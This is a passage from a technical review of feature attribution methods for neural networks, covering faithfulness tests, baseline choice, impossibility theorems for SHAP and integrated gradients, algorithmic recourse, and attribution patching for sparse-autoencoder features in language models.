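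*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the data. The experiments used images containing more than one object, with networks trained to classify one of them and ignore the rest. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the modified checks. According to the paper, this kind of test therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

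There are still reasons to doubt guided backpropagation. On ordinary photographs, Kavak and Wachinger found that its map for the correct class and its map for a random wrong class had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Passing a sanity check is also only a minimum requirement, as Sarpong and Commey point out. An attribution can change with the network's weights and still describe the network badly.

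### How the replacement value changes the ranking

In the four-feature example, the replacement value was zero. Suppose the experimenter instead uses each feature's average in the data, and the averages are 8.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Each replacement now lowers its feature by 0.5, so the drop in output depends only on the feature's weight. The mean output in the deletion test is 17.5 for gradient × input and 16.25 for the plain gradient. The plain gradient now does better, whereas gradient × input did better with zero, although the model and both rankings are the same.

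Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general result of this kind for linear models. With zero as the replacement, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over many randomly masked copies of the input, all tie with it. If the experimenter adds random noise to the features instead, the paper concludes that the plain gradient is best. (This second conclusion needs noise that lowers the features on average. The noise in the proof is between 0 and 1, which would raise the output fastest if the largest weights came first.)

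One study evaluated attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 14,000 explanations and 11 replacement schemes (including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels). The methods' deletion ranking changed substantially from one scheme to another.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but because the test relies heavily on unnatural images. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal activations were from those of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were highly unnatural by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion may therefore give the best score to whichever method makes the image look normal soonest. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less stable too.

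None of the existing schemes both removed information thoroughly and kept the images natural. Some replacement images still led the network to predict a class with confidence. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can restore what was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a deletion test will remove the snow first, and the generative model will put it back. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image optimised so that the output of the network's last internal layer is close to zero. This image gives a better compromise between removing information and looking natural, but a separate one has to be optimised for each network.

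Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found a milder effect. They measured the insertion area minus the deletion area on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, though Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blurring. Their ranking is less likely to change than that of the dozen or more methods Picard and colleagues compared, because there are only three and their scores are so different.

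Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues' own method, is a network trained to produce attributions that score well on insertion and deletion tests, so its high scores are not independent evidence of faithfulness. Even with this training, it ranked only fifth on VGG16, an older network.

Møller and colleagues also point out that any single ranking rests on the assumption that the best set of three features contains the best set of two, which they consider unrealistic for many models. When features interact, the most useful single feature may not belong to the most useful pair, in which case no ranking can be best at every step of the curve.

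Tests can also disagree because they remove different amounts of information. Some tests for language models weaken each token according to its attribution instead of deleting whole tokens. The total amount removed may then differ greatly between two attribution methods because one spreads its scores more widely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected information loss to compare such methods fairly.

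### Tasks with known answers

Artificial tasks, such as Arras and colleagues' addition and subtraction tasks, avoid some of these problems. Sarpong and Commey describe another such task for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied this approach to tabular data. Each of three tasks had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. In the linear task, the label depended on weighted sums. The sparse task added squares, sines and products, and the interaction task relied mostly on products of two features. Katakam trained a small network on each task and compared its attributions with an answer calculated from the formula that generated the labels. The table gives the average rank correlation between the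 attributions and that answer.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient × input with a filter that suppresses directions in which the gradient is usually small. It gave the least weight to irrelevant features on all three tasks, but LIME was better at picking out the relevant features in the linear task (91.5 against 89.5 per cent), and SHAP was better by 0.1 percentage points in the sparse task. LIME did well on the linear task and came last on the other two, as one would expect of a method that fits a linear model.

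Katakam then ran ROAR on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card defaults. Integrated gradients did best on the income data and LIME on the credit card data, while AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. The differences were tiny, at most 0.010 on areas of about 0.4. On the income data, removing the top 5 to 10 per cent of features slightly raised accuracy for four of the five methods, probably because other features carried the same information.

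The known answers are an uncertain test of faithfulness because they come from the formula behind the data, while a faithful attribution should describe the network. The networks for the sparse and interaction tasks fitted all their training examples, including random errors in the labels, and were right about 85 per cent of the time on new ones, so they may well have used features that the formula ignores. For these two tasks, the known answers were also calculated by applying gradient × input to the true formula. This may favour AGOP-IxG, although plain gradient × input did worse than SHAP on both.

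### Do generative paths improve attributions?

When integrated gradients starts from a black image, its straight path passes through darkened images that look unnatural. Several recent methods instead follow a curved path made by a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. The reported gains are large, but these methods change both the starting image and the path.

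Kavak and Wachinger separated the two changes. They compared 15 attribution methods on nine tests, using three image datasets and two classifiers. They built curved paths with a diffusion model and a flow-matching model called PixelDiT.

They began by straightening each path while keeping its starting image. With the diffusion model, the straight path was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no significant difference in the rest. They then swapped the starting images between photographs, which improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. Finally, they dropped the generative model and started from random noise. This was better than the full method with the diffusion model in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in none. Compared with the full method with PixelDiT, it was better in 23 and worse in 5.

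The best method overall simply averaged integrated gradients over 16 random noise images. It came first on seven of the nine tests.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Generative path, diffusion | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 |
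| Generative path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

This is good evidence that the generative models were unnecessary. Straightening the paths and swapping the starting images each changed only one thing. Using a straight path from plain noise changed both, and it rarely made the scores worse. The results are weaker evidence that noise is the best baseline. Every removal test replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably closer to that colour than black is, so the tests may favour noise for the reason that Picard and colleagues identified. Even the best-scoring method's correlation with removal effects was only 0.207.

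The tests also produce conflicting rankings. The absolute gradient had the worst deletion score but beat both generative methods on insertion. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that the top method on one test was often at the bottom on another. They recommend using several tests and reporting where the results differ.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods can agree and still be wrong, because many of them use the same gradients and can therefore make the same mistake. LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give zero scores to both inputs of the network that checks whether its inputs are equal, although both inputs matter. Katakam calls agreement a circular standard because it rewards methods for resembling one another.

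Two attributions can also disagree without either being wrong. In the four-feature example, the two rankings are opposites, but each correctly predicts which replacements matter most for a different choice of replacement value.

### What a score needs to state

A faithfulness score means little unless the perturbation, baseline and output are specified. The choice of output alone can hide a large difference. In the four-feature example with zero as the replacement, the mean deletion scores were 4.5 and 10.5. If the model converts its output to a probability with the logistic curve, the scores become 0.84 and 0.87, because most of the drop in the raw output happens while the probability is still close to 1. Kavak and Wachinger compute attributions for the logit but use the probability for their deletion and insertion curves.

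Published scores for the same method can differ widely. For integrated gradients, the insertion area minus the deletion area averages 0.374 in Møller and colleagues' main comparison and 0.013 in Kavak and Wachinger's. Møller and colleagues blurred pixels for insertion and set them to zero for deletion, while Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour for both. The studies also used different networks and partly different images, so the two numbers can't show whether integrated gradients was more faithful in one study than in the other.

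## Does an attribution say what happens when the feature changes?

Two features can have the same attribution and opposite effects. For example, three models might each take a single input feature, x, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0. Model A returns x. Model B's output rises with a slope of 3 until x = 1, then falls with a slope of −1. Model C's output falls with a slope of −4 until x = 1, then rises with a slope of 4.

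| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x = 2 minus the output at x = 0, so integrated gradients, SHAP and every other complete method agree. A and B both have an attribution of 2, but raising x to 2.5 raises A's output and lowers B's. C has an attribution of 0, although its output responds more strongly to a small change in x than A's or B's. A very small network can produce these curves. B, for example, is 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1).

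Returning x to 0 lowers the output by 2 in both A and B, so the attribution of 2 is correct for that change, but reading it as a rate is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey write that, without strong extra assumptions, no standard method supports the claim that one more unit of a feature changes the prediction by the feature's score.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the attributions for one input and has to decide whether a hypothesis about the model's behaviour near that input is true, for example that raising x raises the output. The person can use any decision rule, including a randomized one.

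A rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of accepting the hypothesis across all models for which the hypothesis is true. Its specificity is its lowest probability of rejecting the hypothesis across all models for which it is false. A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, so they add up to 2. A rule that ignores the attributions and accepts with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so they add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can have a total above 1.

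For example, models A and B both have an attribution of 2, so any rule based only on attribution must accept the hypothesis with the same probability for both. If that probability is 0.9, the rule is right 90 per cent of the time for A and 10 per cent of the time for B.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the hypothesis is about. With a baseline of 1.9 instead of 0, the three attributions would be 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4, which have the same signs as the slopes. For SHAP, which averages over a dataset, only some of the data need to lie outside the neighbourhood. The theorem also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

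The proof constructs pairs of models like A and B. It starts with two curves that behave in opposite ways near the input and extends each to the baseline, choosing the outputs there so that both curves get the same attribution. For several features, it adds up one curve per feature, and by linearity the attributions of the sum are the sums of the curves' attributions. Completeness then determines each curve's attribution, provided that features which never affect the output score zero, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. For example, A(x₁) + C(x₂) and B(x₁) + C(x₂) both have attributions of 2 and 0, so even the scores of all the features can't distinguish the two models.

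"No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst case over a class of models, for someone who knows little about the model apart from its attributions. It doesn't mean that attributions are wrong half the time in practice. A rule could be right about nearly every trained network and still have a total of 1, because a single pair of models like A and B is enough to lower the total to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, averaged over randomly drawn models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, but trained networks may not resemble those models.

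### Are trained networks worst cases?

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on ordinary networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed curves. The plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover, did better in some of the tests.

Results from language models are more encouraging, at least for gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of single-feature ablations that had any effect. This is good evidence that trained language models are far from the worst case for activation × gradient. We can't infer from this how well SHAP or integrated gradients would have done.

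### How far a gradient can be trusted

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The limit depends on the model's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes. Suppose the slope is s at the input and changes by at most M per unit of x. If x changes by Δ, the change in the output differs from sΔ by at most ½MΔ². The predicted sign is correct for any change smaller than 2|s|/M. With a slope of 1 and M = 4, for example, it is correct for changes of less than 0.5.

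Beyond that range it can fail badly. Model B has a slope of −1 at x = 2, so the gradient predicts that lowering x to 0.5 will raise the output from 2 to 3.5. The output actually falls to 1.5, because the change goes past the peak at x = 1.

Curvature also determines how far a complete attribution can differ from the gradient. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that are complete and linear, give unused features a score of zero, and change their scores only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly. They prove that the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder is proportional to the largest curvature and to the number of features. In a nearly linear model, the scores are therefore close to the gradient times the distance. The bound does not apply to models B and C, whose sharp corners have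 no finite curvature, and it is probably weak for an image with thousands of pixels.

Engineers rarely know how large the curvature of a trained network can be. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how useful an explanation is without this knowledge. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the original prediction does. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on the size of the gradient. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

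A small wiggle is enough to make a gradient useless. The function

x − 0.01·sin(1000(x − 2))

never differs from model A by more than 0.01, so raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises the output by about 0.5. But its slope at x = 2 is −9. The gradient is correct for extremely small changes and has the wrong sign for any change that an engineer would care about.

Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. Averaging SHAP values over a dataset doesn't help, because any finite number of explanations has the same weakness. These results are for tabular data and concern what someone can rule out with certainty, so attributions could still be right most of the time. The researchers still consider explanations useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code.

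### Spurious features and misleading zeros

People use attributions to check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to this task, which means testing whether the output responds to the feature near a given input. Model C and a model that ignores x both have an attribution of 0, so an attribution of 0 doesn't show that a model ignores the feature. A high attribution doesn't show that the output will respond to a small change either, because the response may have saturated.

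With several features, even the ranking can be wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only feature relevant to a prediction has a SHAP score of 0 and the irrelevant features have scores other than 0. The same thing happens with this function of two binary features:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

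Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. At (1, 1), where the output is 1, adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ gets the remaining 0.5. But switching x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while switching x₁ to 0 raises it to 2.

In this case, checking another input would reveal the mistake, since x₁ scores 1 at (1, 0), but this doesn't always work. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg construct a function on ring-shaped data whose first feature has a SHAP score of 0 at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. They hid the dependence by choosing the function's outputs for combinations of feature values that SHAP evaluates but that never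 occur in the data.

They also prove that there is a simple fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately and compute SHAP values on the shuffled data. A small average absolute score across the whole shuffled dataset then shows that changing the feature has little effect on the model's predictions, but a zero score for a single input does not.

### Advice on changing a decision

The theorem also applies to algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. If A and B were credit models and x was an applicant's number of bank accounts, x would have the same attribution score in both models, but the applicant would need opposite advice for each.

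In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) examined this problem in lending. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and they often choose these reasons using SHAP or LIME. In one example, the applicant could not change the decision by changing any one of the four features with the highest SHAP scores. Some, such as age, were impossible to change, and the others, such as credit utilisation, did not affect the decision enough on their own. Only monthly income and a feature for multiple credit lines could change the decision on their own, and neither was among the four. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse".

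They propose a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to one feature that lead to the desired decision. Their toy example is a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. If every feature scores 0, either the decision is fixed or the applicant would have to change several features at once.

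### Querying the model directly

A responsiveness score comes from running the model on the changes in question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally, defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs near the original. Their guarantee for ten features requires about 20,000 evaluations, but a narrower question can take far fewer. If 1 per cent of the allowed changes to a feature would reverse a decision, testing 300 of them at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does.

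Testing changes to a feature directly requires no more access to the model than SHAP does. The main drawback is that each result covers only the input and range of changes that the researcher tested. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly when several features can change together.

Defenders of attribution methods mostly accept the theorem and argue about what it means in practice. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that imperfect explanations can still help scientists by suggesting hypotheses to test, and that the theorem is a reason to prefer methods designed for a specific task. The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism" and treats such criticisms mostly as guidance for future research. Sarpong and Commey read the result as a choice about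 which axioms to keep. None of these positions contradicts the theorem, which concerns people who draw conclusions from attributions without testing them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, be stable and put every feature in order. Direct queries can't solve this, because equally good models may rely on different features.

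### Choosing a feature to steer

Engineers who want to steer a language model often look for internal features whose activations correlate with the behaviour they want to change. Guo and colleagues prove that such correlations generally don't determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. Suppose two internal features, a₁ and a₂, have equal activations on every available prompt, and compare two possible models of the output:

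a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₂ − 100(a₁ − a₂)

The two models give the same output on every prompt, so no statistic based on the activations and outputs can distinguish them. But raising a₁ alone by 1 raises the first model's output by 1 and lowers the second model's by 99. The gradients with respect to a₁ are 1 and −99, so a backward pass can distinguish the models.

An attribution is still useful for deciding which features to test. Testing each of the 32,768 features in the GPT-2 Small SAE at two strengths would take 65,536 runs for a single prompt. Testing the 20 highest-scoring features at four strengths takes 80 runs. The shortlist should probably include features with large gradients as well as those with large complete attributions, because complete attributions alone would miss the feature in model C.

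The tests need to cover both directions and the sizes of change the engineer plans to use. In model B, lowering x from 2 to 1 raises the output from 2 to 3, but lowering x to 0.5 reduces the output to 1.5. The engineer can't locate that turning point from the attribution of 2 or the slope of −1.

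## Do attributions to internal features match the effects of intervening on them?

Researchers score internal features with the same methods they use for words and pixels. These scores are convenient to test, because an experimenter can change a feature while the model runs and compare the effect with the feature's score. The two often match closely when the score comes from the gradient of the same output that the experimenter measures. The match is much weaker in the one detailed study where the scores explained a separate classifier trained on the model's activations.

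### Attribution patching

Activation × gradient estimates the drop in the output if an internal feature goes to zero. For an SAE feature, the gradient is a dot product:

∂y/∂aⱼ = fⱼ · ∂y/∂x

Here y is the output, x is the layer's activation vector and fⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. One backward pass gives ∂y/∂x, and each feature then needs only one dot product.

Zero is not always the most informative replacement. Someone studying how a model recalls the location of a landmark might run it on "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in". Activation patching copies one activation from the second run into the first and records how the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating this change from the gradient:

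Δy ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ is the activation on the other prompt. When a′ = 0, the formula gives the negative of the activation × gradient score, because it predicts the change in the output rather than the drop.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping each one, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to rank components, then check the highest-ranked ones with activation patching.

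### A saturated attention head

This filter can miss important components when the response is saturated. Suppose an attention head gives a token weight σ(s), where s is the token's attention score and σ is the sigmoid function, and adds 4σ(s) to a logit. The score is 5 on one prompt and −1 on the other.

| Swap | Weight before the swap | Gradient before the swap | Estimated change in logit | Actual change |
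|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to −1 | 0.993 | 0.027 | −0.16 | −2.90 |
| −1 to 5 | 0.269 | 0.786 | +4.72 | +2.90 |

The sigmoid is almost flat at a score of 5, so the estimated effect of lowering the score to −1 is 18 times too small. The estimate for raising it from −1 to 5 is too large, because the gradient is steep at −1 and the curve flattens as the score rises. Underestimates are worse for screening, because checking the top-ranked components will catch an exaggerated score but miss a component whose score is wrongly near zero.

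Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct −2.90. Doing it for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two more forward passes.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between the two activations, also works. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses it to score SAE features, with ten steps from a baseline of zero. In the example, ten evenly spaced points between 5 and −1 give −2.90.

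Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature instead, which for a single activation is half the squared change times the second derivative. It improves the estimate in the example only from −0.16 to −0.63, because the curve bends too much over such a large change. They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Swapping one attention head had an effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174, which ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Splitting the change into smaller steps generally makes the correction more accurate.

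Estimates can also go wrong when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises a logit by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. The average measures how much a component matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the logit.

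### Accuracy in trained models

The accuracy of attribution patching depends heavily on what the experimenter swaps. Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with the effects of real swaps in several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Swapped activation | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% |
| Output of a neuron | 4–6% |
| Input to a neuron's nonlinear function | 33–35% |
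| Residual stream at one position | 42–45% |

The large errors for the residual stream are unsurprising, because swapping it replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position. Estimates for connections between components can also be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in real effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

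The estimates were much better for SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 between the estimated and real effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also reports that the estimates are generally good for SAE features but sometimes too low. These results fit Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients usually predict the sign of an ablation's effect.

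The remaining errors follow patterns that researchers can use to correct them. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. Many errors on a given prompt also have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates.

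The error in a component's attribution also tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so a correction learned from earlier prompts can help with new ones. For factual completions, such corrections reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

### Importance and direction

An attribution score can reflect how much a feature matters but have the wrong sign. Importance faithfulness is the correlation between the absolute values of the scores and those of the intervention effects, while directional faithfulness is the same correlation with the signs kept. If three features have scores of −3, 2 and −1 and effects of 3, −2 and 1, importance faithfulness is 1 and directional faithfulness is −1. An engineer using these scores to steer the model would choose the right features but push each one in the wrong direction.

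In their October 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Xie and Al-Moubayed measured attributions and intervention effects separately. They ran the model on film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn the layer 7 activations at the last token into 32,768 features. They then trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from these features. The linear probe was 76.1 per cent accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5 per cent accurate.

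To explain each probe's outputs, the researchers computed SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, with average activations as the baseline. They compared these attributions with the probe's own weights, which require no attribution method.

The interventions acted on GPT-2 itself. The researchers ablated a feature or added a set amount to it, scaled to its usual activation, and measured how much this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". Their main test covered the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 per cent of the validation reviews. They steered these features one at a time, at the last token only. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

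| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Small network | Size of input weights | −0.011 | none (no sign) |

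An importance correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 is weak, accounting for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in the features' ranks. For the small network, the attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between their absolute scores, so here too agreement between methods was poor evidence of faithfulness.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the steering test on ten random sets of 20 features, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction. Sets this small could easily miss a modest correlation, because with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even in a single test. The average correlations over the ten sets were similar to those for all 116 features, at 0.264 for the importance of the linear probe's SHAP scores and 0.320 for the direction of its weights. But the sets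 overlapped and came from the same 116 features, so they do not provide independent confirmation.

### Why averaged scores lose their direction

The near-zero directional correlations may reflect how the researchers averaged the scores. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

weight × (mean activation in the evaluation reviews − mean activation in the background reviews)

The 2,000 evaluation reviews and the 100 background reviews are random samples from the same dataset. A feature's average activation should be almost equal in the two samples, so the sign of the difference is largely due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the evaluation reviews. If its average in the background reviews is 0.52, its score is −0.04, and if that average is 0.48, its score is +0.04. In both cases, adding 1 to the feature's activation raises the probe's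 output by 2.

The weight gives the direction of this effect on the probe, which probably explains why, in GPT-2, weights predicted direction better than averaged attributions did.

Scores for single reviews avoid this problem. For each of 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores for that review and with their average scores. The single-review scores seemed to match the effects far better at first, but many features with high average scores were inactive in a given review, so ablating them did nothing. The next table therefore includes only active features.

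| Probe | Importance, single review | Importance, averaged | Direction, single review | Direction, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Small network | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

The single-review scores did better than the averages on direction in about nine out of ten reviews, but their correlations were still weak. Much of the gap comes from the averages' negative correlations. Since every review uses the same averages, one unlucky background sample could have produced most of this effect. On importance, the averages did at least as well as the single-review scores.

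### Added and deleted words

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then used AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the scores distinguished features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones.

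SHAP scores for single sentences reached 0.792 for added words but only 0.520 for deleted ones. The correlation between the scores and the effects of ablating features in the edited sentence was 0.536 for additions and 0.254 for deletions. The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of deletions and 70 per cent of additions, so a less reliable measure of sentiment doesn't explain the poor result for deletions.

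Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A missing word is also hard to find by scoring the sentence that lacks it, because the features for that word may be inactive there. The position of the edit may matter too. An added word came right before the final full stop, where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The test therefore doesn't isolate the difference between a word's presence and absence.

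### The probe is not the model

The study's most important limit is that its scores explain a probe, while its interventions measure effects on GPT-2. A probe learns whatever helps it predict the label. For example, a feature for exclamation marks might help it recognise enthusiastic reviews even if GPT-2's later layers never use that feature to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP could then describe the probe perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to find out whether features affect the language model's output. It is a good test of the common practice of using probes to find features, but not of attribution methods in general.

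Zhang and Wang found correlations of over 0.999 in the same language model, but they used gradients of the output they measured. The mismatch between probe and model is therefore a likely cause of the weak results, though other differences could contribute. Zhang and Wang studied a different task, used different SAEs and swapped activations between similar prompts. They also used a type of correlation that depends heavily on the few features with the largest effects, whereas a rank correlation gives every feature equal weight. A more direct test would compute activation × gradient for the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference on Xie and Al-Moubayed's 116 features.

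The study also covers only one small model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The researchers set the steering strength using a third probe at layer 11, so that strength may not have suited the logit difference they measured.

### Steering attribution

A steering vector affects the output by changing the features in later layers. Some of these features respond strongly to the vector, and some strongly affect the output, but they are often different features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) introduces steering attribution, which multiplies the two quantities:

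steering attribution = ∂A/∂s × ∂L/∂A

Here, s is the steering strength, A is a feature's activation, and L is the output being explained. The table shows a made-up example with three features.

| Feature | Response to steering, ∂A/∂s | Effect on output, ∂L/∂A | Steering attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Feature P responds most to the steering vector and feature Q has the strongest effect on the output, but feature R transmits most of the vector's effect on the output. A feature like P may have little effect on later layers, and a feature like Q may depend on parts of the prompt that the vector barely affects.

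If these three features are the only routes to the output, their scores add up to ∂L/∂s, which is 3. Raising the steering strength by 0.01 would therefore raise the output by about 0.03. In a real model, the sum has to include every SAE feature at every token position in one layer, plus the reconstruction error. Adding scores from several layers would count the same effect more than once. For larger changes in strength, the method averages the product over several steps between zero and the full strength. Each step takes about as much compute as four forward passes, however many features there are.

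The paper applies the method to Gemma3-27B, a language model that can sometimes report that researchers have added a concept vector, such as one for "bread", to its activations. The researchers also trained a vector that makes these reports more frequent. The features most strongly associated with this vector were for function words and punctuation, but its clearest direct effect was to favour the word "YES". Either gradient alone would have given an incomplete picture.

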